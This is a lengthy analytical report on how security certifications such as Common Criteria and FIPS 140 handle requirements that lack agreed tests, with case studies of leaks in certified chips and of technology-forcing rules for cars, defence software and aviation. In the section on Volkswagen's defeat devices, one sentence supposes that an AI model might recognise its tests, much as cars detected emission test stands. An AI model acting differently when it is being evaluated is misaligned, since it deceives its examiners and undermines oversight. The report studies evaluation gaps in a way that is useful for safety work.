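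The National Security Agency wrote a protection profile for such kernels and published it in 2007, according to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*. But the evaluation of INTEGRITY was already under way in August 2005 (Green Hills Software, 2005), so the evaluators began work while the requirements were still a draft. Sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* dates the certificate to 1 September 2008, so the evaluation took at least three years, even though Green Hills could reuse some evidence from the aviation certificates.

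The certificate's level was "EAL6+", with the plus sign indicating that the NSA had replaced or extended at least a dozen of the standard assurance requirements. David Kleidermacher, a Green Hills executive, told VITA Technologies that the profile included EAL7's formal methods and that some people considered it harder than EAL7. The vendor had to prove the security policy mathematically and show formally that the program matched the design. Tests had to cover every functional requirement. NSA specialists then tried to break in with full access to the source code, according to Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification*.

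This was one way to work without common instructions. The NSA was writing requirements for systems its own government would use, and it had some of the best attackers in the world, so it did not need a method that any commercial laboratory could repeat. Other buyers had to trust its judgement, and a civilian regulator or a smaller country could not have copied the arrangement.

Kleidermacher also called INTEGRITY the first software product certified at this level. That can be true only of the Common Criteria, since Mondex had reached the top level of ITSEC about a decade earlier.

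Green Hills Software (2011) announced that it had earned a second certificate under the same profile in March 2011. The NSA retired the profile that year, reasoning that a kernel's conformance alone did not give enough confidence in the larger system built around it. By Green Hills's account, INTEGRITY was the only operating system ever certified against the profile. The profile therefore led to one vendor's product and no competition, much like the higher classes of the Orange Book.

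The NSA's reason for retiring the profile has merit. Even with a perfect kernel separating compartments, secrets will leak if an administrator connects the wrong two. But the same objection applies to every certified component, including firewalls and chips, and a system built on a weak kernel is hardly safer.

### The American retreat

The US scheme has since given up assurance levels almost entirely. In 2024 it certified 73 products, all against protection profiles with no EAL, according to jtsec. Each profile describes in detail the tests for a particular type of product. The scheme also requires "exact conformance". A product's security target must contain the profile's requirements and nothing more, apart from options the profile allows, so a vendor that has proved its design correct cannot get credit for the proof.

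The sec-certs *Common Criteria* records for June 2026 list an American certificate for Junos, the operating system of Juniper's network equipment, at EAL1. The same national scheme had issued an EAL6+ certificate for INTEGRITY eighteen years earlier.

This approach makes verdicts more consistent, which is an aim of the ISO/IEC drafting rules. Two laboratories that send a firewall the same malformed message should reach the same verdict. But evaluators may miss a serious design flaw if no test in the profile covers it.

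Defenders of high assurance think the loss is enormous. Green Hills Software (2008), which was selling its own high-assurance kernel, called the security gap between that kernel and products at EAL4+ "immense". It also complained that EAL4+ did not require anyone to examine the source code, but this is wrong. A table in Common Criteria's *Guide for the Transition from CC v2.3 to CC v3.1 for ADV* shows that the version then in use already required source code at EAL4, although evaluators needed to see only part of it. Green Hills's broader point still holds, because a test with a fixed list of inputs cannot replace an expert who studies the design and looks for something its designers missed.

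The retreat probably hurt American buyers less than it appears. Hardly any general-purpose product had gone beyond EAL4, and the Windows example shows that an EAL4 certificate could mean very little. The few vendors who had been willing to go beyond EAL4 lost the most.

### What "high" means in Europe

The European Union kept a high assurance level but changed what it measures. Its EUCC scheme has issued certificates since 2025. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based its draft of the scheme on the Common Criteria and the Common Methodology.

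EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which its regulation, (EU) 2024/482, defines by how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities and how capable an attacker they assume. Of the five Common Criteria grades for vulnerability analysis, the first two count as substantial and the other three as high. A product can therefore earn a "high" certificate without any formal proof. An EAL4 evaluation is enough, because it includes the third grade.

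The regulation is stricter about the top two grades, which in effect usually require an examination method to exist first. Certification bodies may normally use these grades only for product types that already have agreed examination documents, such as smart cards, or for products that follow a protection profile on an approved list. They can make exceptions only in justified cases where neither the documents nor a profile is likely to exist in the foreseeable future.

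It is too early to tell how well this works. Sec-certs' *Data* listed 36 EUCC certificates by 8 June 2026, fewer than a tenth of the number vendors earn worldwide under the Common Criteria in a year. Recent French certificates, at EAL4+ and EAL5+, are for software on identity cards and passports. European laboratories already knew how to examine such software. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), the programme entry for a September talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, described 2026 as the first opportunity to assess EUCC's impact. The harder test will come when a vendor asks for one of the top two grades for an unfamiliar product and the certification body has to decide whether to make an exception.

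## What do evaluators do without an agreed test, and what do certificates miss?

FIPS 140 has had a section on one kind of eavesdropping since 2019, but the US government still hasn't approved a way to test for it, so laboratories leave it out of the grade. Under the Common Criteria, laboratories do look for leaks that allow it, relying on skilled attackers instead of a fixed test, but they missed a serious leak for 14 years.

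### How a sealed chip can leak its key

FIPS 140 grades cryptographic modules, which are the chips, boxes and software libraries that encrypt data and hold the keys. The current version, *FIPS PUB 140-3* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies to every federal agency that uses cryptography to protect sensitive information. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificates. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to historical status on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*.

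An attacker doesn't have to open a module to learn its secrets. Take a chip that works through a 256-bit key one bit at a time, doing one operation for a 0 and two for a 1. If each operation takes a microsecond and *h* of the bits are 1s, the whole calculation takes

T = 256 + h microseconds.

Timing the chip tells an attacker only how many 1s the key contains, but recording its power use shows each operation separately, so the attacker can read off the key. Engineers call these non-invasive attacks and can defend against them by making the chip do the same work for every bit, or by mixing random numbers into the calculation so that the measurements no longer depend on the key.

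### A requirement still waiting for its test

FIPS 140-2, published in 2001, put power and timing attacks in a category called "mitigation of other attacks". Vendors could describe their defences there, and laboratories would check them once tests existed.

By 2008, a NIST draft of the next version treated non-invasive attacks as a separate subject. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) required protection against them at the higher levels, although laboratories had no agreed way to check it. The same draft removed another demanding requirement, for a formal model at the top level.

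The final version, published in 2019, took most of its content from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. That standard has a section on non-invasive security but leaves the approved tests to an annex. Schaffer (2020), *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics*, replaced the annex for the US programme, but despite the document's title, NIST had still not defined the requirements. Schaffer (2021) proposed a revision, and NIST gave the public a month to comment. NIST was still working on it in January 2025.

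NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists 19 rounds of changes to the detailed guidance for the standard from July 2023 to 20 November 2026, none of which concerns non-invasive attacks. As of early December 2026, then, FIPS 140-3 has a heading for these attacks but no approved test for them.

In *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) Security Policy Requirements*, Hawes, Calis and Crombie (2023) tell vendors that until NIST defines the requirements, defences against non-invasive attacks count as "mitigation of other attacks", the same category that FIPS 140-2 used in 2001. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) explains that this category is for attacks with no testable requirements yet.

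A vendor with no defence can mark the section "not applicable" and keep its grade. A vendor that has one describes it in the module's security policy, a public document that tells buyers what the certificate covers. Hawes and colleagues ask for a level of detail "similar to what is found on advertisement documentation (product glossies)". This is partly reasonable, since a public document shouldn't help attackers, but it gives buyers something close to advertising in a document that accompanies a government certificate. At Level 4, the highest level, the vendor must also design and document a test of its own defence.

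This is still better than making laboratories pass or fail a defence without an agreed test, because buyers can see from the security policy that nobody graded the defence. But anyone who looks only at the level will probably assume that a Level 4 module resists an attacker with a power probe, which the certificate does not establish.

The SL5 draft standard for AI companies relies on pairs of FIPS 140-certified devices to encrypt long-distance connections. Both devices in a pair could be certified without any protection against non-invasive attacks. That may not matter much if the devices sit in guarded buildings, but attackers with a state's resources might recruit a guard.

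### The gap did produce a test

At a 2011 NIST workshop on how to test for non-invasive attacks, Gilbert Goodwill and colleagues at Cryptography Research, a US security company, presented a statistical method that researchers now use widely, including on products that will never be submitted for certification. ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2016) uses a version of it. FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, so the requirement came four years before its published test.

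This is fairly good evidence for technology-forcing. The method's developers were responding to a standards body that had announced a requirement and was looking for a test, and outsiders adopted the method. But research on power attacks had been under way since the 1990s, so the demand probably shaped the method more than it created the field.

The method compares two sets of power recordings. In one the module encrypts the same message again and again, and in the other it encrypts random messages. If the module leaks nothing, the average power use at any given instant should be the same in both sets. The laboratory calculates

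t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where *m* is the average, *s* the spread of the measurements and *n* their number. Laboratories commonly treat a value beyond ±4.5 as a leak. They don't need to know how an attacker would exploit it, so they don't have to try every known attack. ISO/IEC (2024) call the approach in the second edition "push-button", meaning that the tests are repeatable and moderately priced.

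A pass depends heavily on when the laboratory stops. With *n* measurements in each set and the same spread *s* in both, a difference *d* gives

t = (d/s) × √(n/2).

Suppose a chip leaks a difference only 1% as large as the random spread. With 10,000 measurements per set, *t* is about 0.7 and the chip passes. An attacker who takes 405,000 measurements per set gets a *t* of 4.5. The final draft of the second edition, ISO/IEC (2023), includes a time limit among its pass/fail rules for Level 3. A limit makes results comparable and keeps costs down, but attackers don't have to follow it.

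The test can also fail a sound chip. At a single instant, chance alone pushes *t* beyond 4.5 about seven times in a million. If the instants were independent, a recording with 100,000 of them would produce at least one false alarm roughly half the time. The laboratory can repeat the measurements and count only the instants that fail twice, but then it may overlook weak leaks.

In 2019, Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald, who study the statistics of such tests, reported serious problems with how the first edition had adapted the method. NIST has not given this as its reason for not approving the tests. The obstacle has changed since 2008, because a method now exists and the open question is whether it is good enough to put in a standard. The international bodies have gone ahead, and ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) has separate clauses on non-invasive security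 for Levels 1 and 2, for Level 3 and for Level 4.

### What Level 4 does test

FIPS 140-3 has four levels, following ISO/IEC 19790. According to the American standards institute ANSI, the newest edition of ISO/IEC 19790 covers 11 areas. A module gets a grade for each area, and its overall level is normally its lowest grade.

A Level 1 module can be ordinary software, but a Level 4 module must detect any attempt to cut into it, from any direction, and erase its keys before the attacker reaches them. It must also protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range (atsec, 2020), and resist fault induction, in which an attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage spike, to cause an error that reveals information. Operators must prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a physical token (Corsec, *FIPS 140-3*).

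Laboratories can test most of the physical requirements directly. They can chill the module, vary its power supply or drill into the case, and then see whether the keys are gone. These requirements are hard to meet, but they are much more mature than the requirement on non-invasive attacks.

Even so, Level 4 modules have always been a small minority of those on NIST's list. One reason may be that buyers seldom ask for them. SecureW2 names Level 3 as the usual threshold for certificate authorities, the organisations that use their keys to certify the identity of websites and users. A vendor that builds to Level 4 has to recover the extra cost from the few buyers who want it, a problem Honeywell also had with A1.

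In 1998, IBM's 4758, a secure computer on an expansion card, became the first module to reach Level 4. FIPS 140-1, the version then in force, still required a formal model, and IBM's engineers used the ACL2 theorem prover for theirs. Three years later, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how a dishonest bank employee could extract keys from a 4758 without touching its casing. They sent a sequence of commands that IBM's banking software accepted, then used a circuit board costing about $1,000 to do the rest of the calculation. The attack did not contradict the certificate, which covered the hardware and its lowest layers of software but not the banking program, even though a bank would have bought the card to protect its keys.

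### ROCA: weak keys from certified chips

In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library from the German chip maker Infineon generated weak RSA keys. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting and digitally signing data. Its public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. The library saved time by choosing primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. The researchers called their attack on these keys ROCA.

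An attacker needed only the public key, which people share freely. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, a common size at the time, would take one processor core less than 100 years in the worst case. The work can be split efficiently across many cores, so 1,000 cores would need at most about five weeks.

The library was in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria at EAL5+, including identity cards and laptop security chips. Infineon had introduced the faulty code by 2012, so it went undetected through at least five years of certification. The researchers estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards, which people used to sign contracts and access public services.

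The flaw left a mark that anyone could have checked. Divide an ordinary RSA public number by 11, and the remainder is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. For keys from the faulty library, the remainder was always 1 or 10. Ten ordinary keys would all show that pattern with a probability of only

(2/10)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

An evaluator with a few keys could have noticed this in an afternoon. That is partly hindsight, because somebody first has to think of looking at remainders. But the Masaryk group had earlier compared keys from many libraries and found that each library left its own statistical traces. An examination of one product at a time would not have included that comparison.

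### EUCLEAK: 80 evaluations and one leak

EUCLEAK, which the security laboratory NinjaLab published in 2024, also concerned an Infineon library. This time the keys were sound, but the chip leaked them while signing.

In ECDSA, another common signature method, the chip picks a new secret number for every signature. Anyone who learns one of these numbers can calculate the private key from the signature. The time Infineon's code took to perform one step, called modular inversion, varied with data related to that number. An attacker could detect the variation by holding a probe near the chip for a few minutes. With the private key, the attacker could clone a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to their accounts, if its firmware was older than version 5.7.

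The affected chips and the faulty part of the library had gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and just under 30 certificate maintenances between 2010 and 2024, according to the researchers' paper, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2024). Certificate maintenances are shorter reviews of changes to a certified product. The evaluations applied the fourth of five levels of vulnerability analysis to laptop security chips and the fifth, the highest, to the others. Roche's *EUCLEAK* quotes Infineon's description of one affected family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

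Unlike FIPS laboratories, these evaluators were supposed to look for non-invasive attacks. At the top grades, the laboratory's specialists try to break the chip. They score each successful attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it took. Harder attacks score higher, and a smart card fails the highest grade if any successful attack scores below 31 points. The score gives laboratories a common scale for the attacks they have found, but no way to judge whether they have looked hard enough.

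If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the leak, the chance that all 80 missed it would have been

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

So either the chance was lower than that, or the evaluations were not independent. Some of them very likely weren't. Laboratories may reuse earlier results when a vendor brings back a slightly different chip. This saves a lot of money, but it also means 80 evaluations may amount to only a few real searches of the same code. The detailed evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone examined the inversion step.

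| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Key generation | Signing |
| What an attacker needs | The public key and many processors | The device itself, a probe and specialist skill |
| Certificates | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | Common Criteria, with the top two grades of vulnerability analysis |
| Time before publication | At least 5 years | 14 years |

ROCA did more damage, because attackers could target public keys from anywhere. EUCLEAK mainly concerns people whose device someone might steal, or borrow and return. The attack requires expertise, but more than one team has managed it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced it.

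Other certified chips have had similar leaks. In 2019, researchers recovered keys from an STMicroelectronics laptop security chip, certified at EAL4+, by timing its signatures. In 2021, NinjaLab extracted the key from Google's Titan login device, which used an NXP chip that was last certified in 2015 (Roche recalls the case).

The SL5 draft requires buying encryption devices from two suppliers. This protects against many faults but not necessarily against these, because many brands built their products on Infineon's chips and library. A buyer would need to check that the two devices share no chip or cryptographic library, and the label on the box doesn't list these components.

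### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

A few famous failures don't show how often certification misses serious flaws. Security chips account for a third of all Common Criteria certificates, so some certified chips would have serious flaws even if evaluation worked well, and flaws in uncertified chips don't make headlines.

Janovsky and colleagues, whose sec-certs project collects certificates, trained software to match Common Criteria products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. They found that certain assurance requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence in favour of certification, but the correlation doesn't establish that moving the same product up an assurance level would reduce its flaws.

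The catalogue records flaws under the names people report. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a copy of the EUCLEAK entry, names YubiKey 5 and another Yubico product, and adds only that other uses of an Infineon library "may also be affected". Software that matches product names would count the flaw against Yubico and could miss the certified chips that caused it. The chips' statistics could then show almost nothing of a leak that some 80 evaluations had missed.

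Product type matters more still. The number of catalogue entries for a product is roughly

V = F × d × r,

where *F* is the number of flaws in it, *d* is the share that somebody discovers and *r* is the share of discoveries reported under the product's name. Suppose a chip has 20 flaws, of which researchers find 1% and report a quarter under the right name. Its expected count is 0.05. An operating system with 1,000 flaws, of which researchers find 30% and report all, has a count of 300. The operating system has 50 times as many flaws but 6,000 times as many entries.

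Nearly all products at EAL6 are chips, while operating systems rarely go above EAL4. Comparing products by level would therefore make EAL6 look very effective even if the extra examination achieved nothing. Comparing chips only with other chips would help, but a few manufacturers dominate the market and use the same libraries at several levels.

Research attention can have the opposite effect, because a successful attack on a highly certified product is more newsworthy. Older products have also had more time to collect entries. A vendor that volunteers for a demanding evaluation may be more careful than its competitors, in which case its products would have had fewer flaws anyway.

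### Flaws that evaluators remove before release

Defenders of certification reply that these counts leave out the flaws that vendors fix during an evaluation. A product that started with 100 flaws and had 60 fixed during evaluation would have the same count as one that started with 40 and was never evaluated.

Some evidence supports this reply. In the early years of FIPS 140, NIST surveyed 164 modules that had been through laboratory testing. The laboratories had found security flaws in 80 (49%) and documentation errors in 158 (96%). Testing therefore did more than tick boxes, at least for a standard with mostly concrete tests, although it found documentation errors about twice as often as security flaws. The survey did not compare the value of higher levels, and NIST was reporting on its own programme. The Mondex evaluation also led to a design change before release, though the team writing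 the proof, rather than the evaluators, found the flaw that prompted it.

The laboratories already have much of the data needed to settle the question. Certification bodies could publish, after a delay and without product names, how many flaws evaluators found at each level, how serious they were and whether the vendor fixed them. That would show what evaluation removes. To estimate what it leaves behind, two laboratories could examine the same product without talking to each other. If one finds *a* flaws, the other *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

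N = a × b / c.

With 12 flaws from one laboratory, 10 from the other and 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together the laboratories have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false. Both laboratories would probably have missed EUCLEAK, so the true total is likely higher.

Certification bodies could avoid that problem by planting flaws, including subtle ones, in a test product and giving it to laboratories working at different levels, since they would know exactly what there was to find. They would need more than one product, because even if laboratories found 5 of 12 planted flaws at EAL4 and 9 of 12 at EAL6, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

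## What happened when other fields required what they could not yet do or test?

In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90%, which no car on sale could do. Carmakers made most of the cuts within eleven years. Aviation regulators also set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which was more than engineers could demonstrate. For software, they instead adopted rules about how to write and test it. One big difference is that anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust. Britain's Ministry of Defence took a middle course by requiring mathematical proofs that many of its suppliers considered unrealistic.

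### Cars that had to be 90% cleaner

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in US history.

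The law required far more than existing technology could achieve, but a way to test for compliance already existed. A technician drives the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and stops, collects the exhaust in bags and measures what is in it. The EPA changed the driving sequence in the early 1970s, but California was already testing cars in much the same way.

| Pollutant | Target, in grams per mile | Original model year | National limit in 1975 | What became of the target |
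|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | In force from 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | Congress relaxed it to 1.0, in force from 1981 |

The Act let the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them, and five manufacturers applied. The EPA refused in 1972, but a court told it to reconsider. In April 1973 the agency granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits, and more delays followed.

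The EPA had to work out what was possible before it could judge the applications, but the companies that knew most about this wanted the delay. They also knew little about one another's work, because a legal settlement had forbidden them since 1969 to share research on emission controls. This left an "information vacuum", as Vinsel puts it in *Establishing the State of the Art*, and the EPA held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to fill it. The agency could also test prototypes, and in late 1972 it confirmed that a small Honda with a new type of engine met the 1975 limits. That result made claims of impossibility harder to believe, although it didn't prove that a large American car could meet the limits too.

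Most manufacturers chose the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a coating that helps turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Almost all of them fitted one for the 1975 model year. Lead in petrol ruins the coating, so in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. Around 1980, manufacturers moved to three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides.

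The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a converter for cars in the 1950s, before the law existed. But the law very probably explains why the whole industry adopted converters at once. They were expensive, and drivers gain almost nothing from their own car's cleaner exhaust. The core technology of the three-way converter came mainly from catalyst makers rather than car companies, as we would expect if the technology-forcing argument is right.

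A demanding law doesn't always work this well. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emissions rules with the Department of Transportation's 1969 airbag mandate and argues that the way a regulator implements such a rule strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. In 1972, a federal appeals court accepted that the government could require safety devices that still needed development, but it sent the airbag rule back because the crash-test dummy was too loosely specified. For example, the rule didn't properly specify how flexible the dummy's neck should be, so two laboratories could crash the same car and disagree about whether it passed. The government wrote a better specification, but the political dispute continued, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

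### Cars that recognised the test

Once engineers know the exact test, they can design a car to pass it without being clean on the road. US law bans "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving. In 1998, makers of heavy diesel engines settled a case over about 1.3 million engines whose software let nitrogen oxide emissions rise at motorway speeds to save fuel.

Volkswagen cheated more elaborately, with software that used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect when the car was on a test stand. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold such cars in the United States for about six years before admitting the deception in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

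Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They didn't need access to the software or a theory of how it worked. The official test had missed the pollution, but it could still be measured on the road, and European regulators later added road tests.

If examiners suspect that an AI model recognises their tests, they can likewise make the tests more like ordinary use, but they have no comparable instrument for measuring the model's aims.

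### Proof by order of the Ministry of Defence

Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 covered safety-critical software, whose failure could kill people. A minister told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence was writing its own standard because no adequate one existed (Hansard, 1989). The draft, published in May 1989, required developers to specify such software mathematically and formally verify it. The verification had to cover the link between the specification and the code, which the Orange Book had left to informal argument.

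Several defence companies tried to get the draft standard withdrawn, according to Jones and Thomas (2020) in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*. Critics said the required level of formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, agreed that no standard approach yet offered a complete solution, though they suspected that each side was exaggerating the other's views. By contrast, Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared the standard's testing requirements with what was then possible and presented the gap as a challenge to toolmakers.

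The ministry kept the requirement in its interim standard of April 1991 and in the full version of August 1997. It made the interim standard compulsory for SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to take off or land. The software company Praxis wrote the program. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues say they believe SHOLIS was the first project completed under the interim standard.

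The engineers began with a specification of about 300 pages, much of it in Z, the notation used for the Mondex purse. They carried out about 150 proofs on the specification and design, for example to confirm that an operation had a defined and permitted result in every situation where the crew might use it.

The engineers wrote nearly all the SHOLIS code in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada. Like Gypsy's tools, SPARK's tools turn a program into statements to prove. If a line divides a total by a count, one statement will be that the count cannot be zero at that point. The tools generated about 9,000 statements for SHOLIS and proved 6,800 of them without human help. The engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive prover or informal arguments.

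The team also recorded how many faults each stage found and how much work it took. These are the main checking stages, from an earlier paper, King, Hammond and colleagues' *The Value of Verification*:

| Stage | Share of all faults found | Share of total effort | Faults ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
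| Tests of individual parts | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

The project took 19 person-years, of which the Z proofs took less than six person-months. The proofs found as many faults as the tests of individual parts did, with a tenth of the effort.

Some of this advantage comes from timing, since the Z proofs were done first, when there were the most faults left to find. But a comparison within the project suggests that timing does not explain all of it. While the provers worked on the specification, another team studied the same document to write tests for the finished system. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. However, this was one project with about 330 faults, and nobody had seriously analysed how severe they were. Three of the paper's four authors also worked for Praxis, which owned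 SPARK.

SPARK's proofs also missed faults that tests found in two small but critical calculations, because the proofs could not represent rounding errors precisely. Other faults came from the original requirements, the weakness Peter Neumann had warned about.

Even so, SHOLIS shows that the companies were too pessimistic, at least about simple systems. The code proofs took about 190 working days (4% of 19 years, at 250 days a year) and covered 27,000 lines of declarations and statements, or about 140 lines a day, compared with the 1987 estimate of 2 to 6 for Gypsy. The comparison favors SHOLIS because much of its code needed only a proof that it would not crash. SHOLIS also ran as a single process on one processor, and King and colleagues doubt that they could have proved as much about a heavily distributed system.

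SPARK was older than the ministry's requirement, just as the Orange Book's tools were older than the Orange Book. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings first defined the language in 1987, and its origins go back to security research in the 1970s. The requirement did help to improve it. SHOLIS exposed many weaknesses in the tools, and Praxis fixed a number of them in later releases, according to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*.

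By 2013, a single computer could redo the SHOLIS proofs in about 11 minutes, leaving 440 statements for people to deal with, whereas the original project had needed weeks and left 2,200. Grazebrook (2016), who quotes these figures, objects that they don't show how much useful software a team can produce for a given effort. Faster computers also account for part of the gain. But some developers have since adopted proof for their own reasons. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* lists NVIDIA among a few companies that now use SPARK to prove critical software correct.

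Chapman also describes a project that used SPARK mainly to satisfy the regulator. The developers generated ordinary Ada code with another tool and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The conversion forced them to change the code late in the project, progress slowed, and the system did not meet its requirements.

When Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, was considering a new system built with SPARK, someone at a meeting warned that the regulator might always demand evidence as strong as SPARK's proofs in future. NATS bought the system anyway. Jones and Thomas report that large European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory for the most critical software under IEC 61508, an international safety standard.

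In January 2005, the ministry changed its approach by revising a companion standard, 00-56, to ask for a safety case, in which the supplier argues from evidence that its system is safe. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that this gave suppliers more flexibility than compulsory processes did, especially if they used commercial products. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete that April. But suppliers still needed guidance on software, which Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) says proved "elusive", and 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards.

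The ministry brought the standard back in 2014 as a new interim version, which recommended civil standards that do not require formal proof. The proof requirement had lasted 14 years, and the ministry dropped it after SHOLIS had shown that developers could meet it, so technical immaturity was probably not the main reason.

### Once in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. If an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each one's share is

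10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this with 99% confidence would take

t = ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours,

or about 525,000 years. Even 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 300 years, and the manufacturer could not change the software in the meantime.

Engineers can get around this for physical parts by combining less reliable components. If one computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two with separate power supplies will rarely fail together. But two computers running the same program have the same bugs.

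Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible shortcuts for NASA. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this with data from a real program and a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. If the trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

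Another is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about as much testing as the original problem required, which Butler and Finelli call a "terrible bind".

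Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a failure-free record allows us to predict. If we have no other evidence about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t* failure-free hours will survive another *s* hours is roughly

t ÷ (t + s).

After a system has run for 100,000 hours without a failure, its chance of failing on the next ten-hour flight is about 1 in 10,000. The aviation target allows 1 in 100 million. Good evidence about how engineers built the system can improve the estimate, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give that evidence. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

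### What aviation requires instead

The aviation industry's 1992 software standard, DO-178B, does not require a failure rate, because it considers the available methods for estimating one unreliable. It requires more of developers the more harm their software could do. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must do the most, including planning, reviews, tracing each requirement to the code, and very thorough testing. Its successor, DO-178C, takes the same approach.

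One of the tests shows how this works. Suppose an alarm should sound if an aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. Level A testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes four tests:

| Low? | Wheels up? | Flaps up? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
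| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

With *n* conditions, testers need at least *n* + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, and an auditor can check whether the testers ran them all. But if the alarm should also depend on speed and nobody wrote that down, every test can pass and the alarm will still be wrong.

Defenders of this approach argue that a duty that auditors can check is better than a failure rate that no one can demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) recommends no longer claiming extremely low failure rates that can't be demonstrated. Defenders can also point to airliners' excellent safety record, although even 300 million hours without a catastrophic software failure would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one failure per 100 million hours.

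Critics reply that nobody has shown how much reliability these duties produce. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what they can miss. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software met its requirements, but Boeing had misjudged the danger and how pilots would respond.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that in at least one meaningful case, developers can measure how reliable their software is. Standards are unlikely to require this measurement because it isn't practical everywhere, so a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

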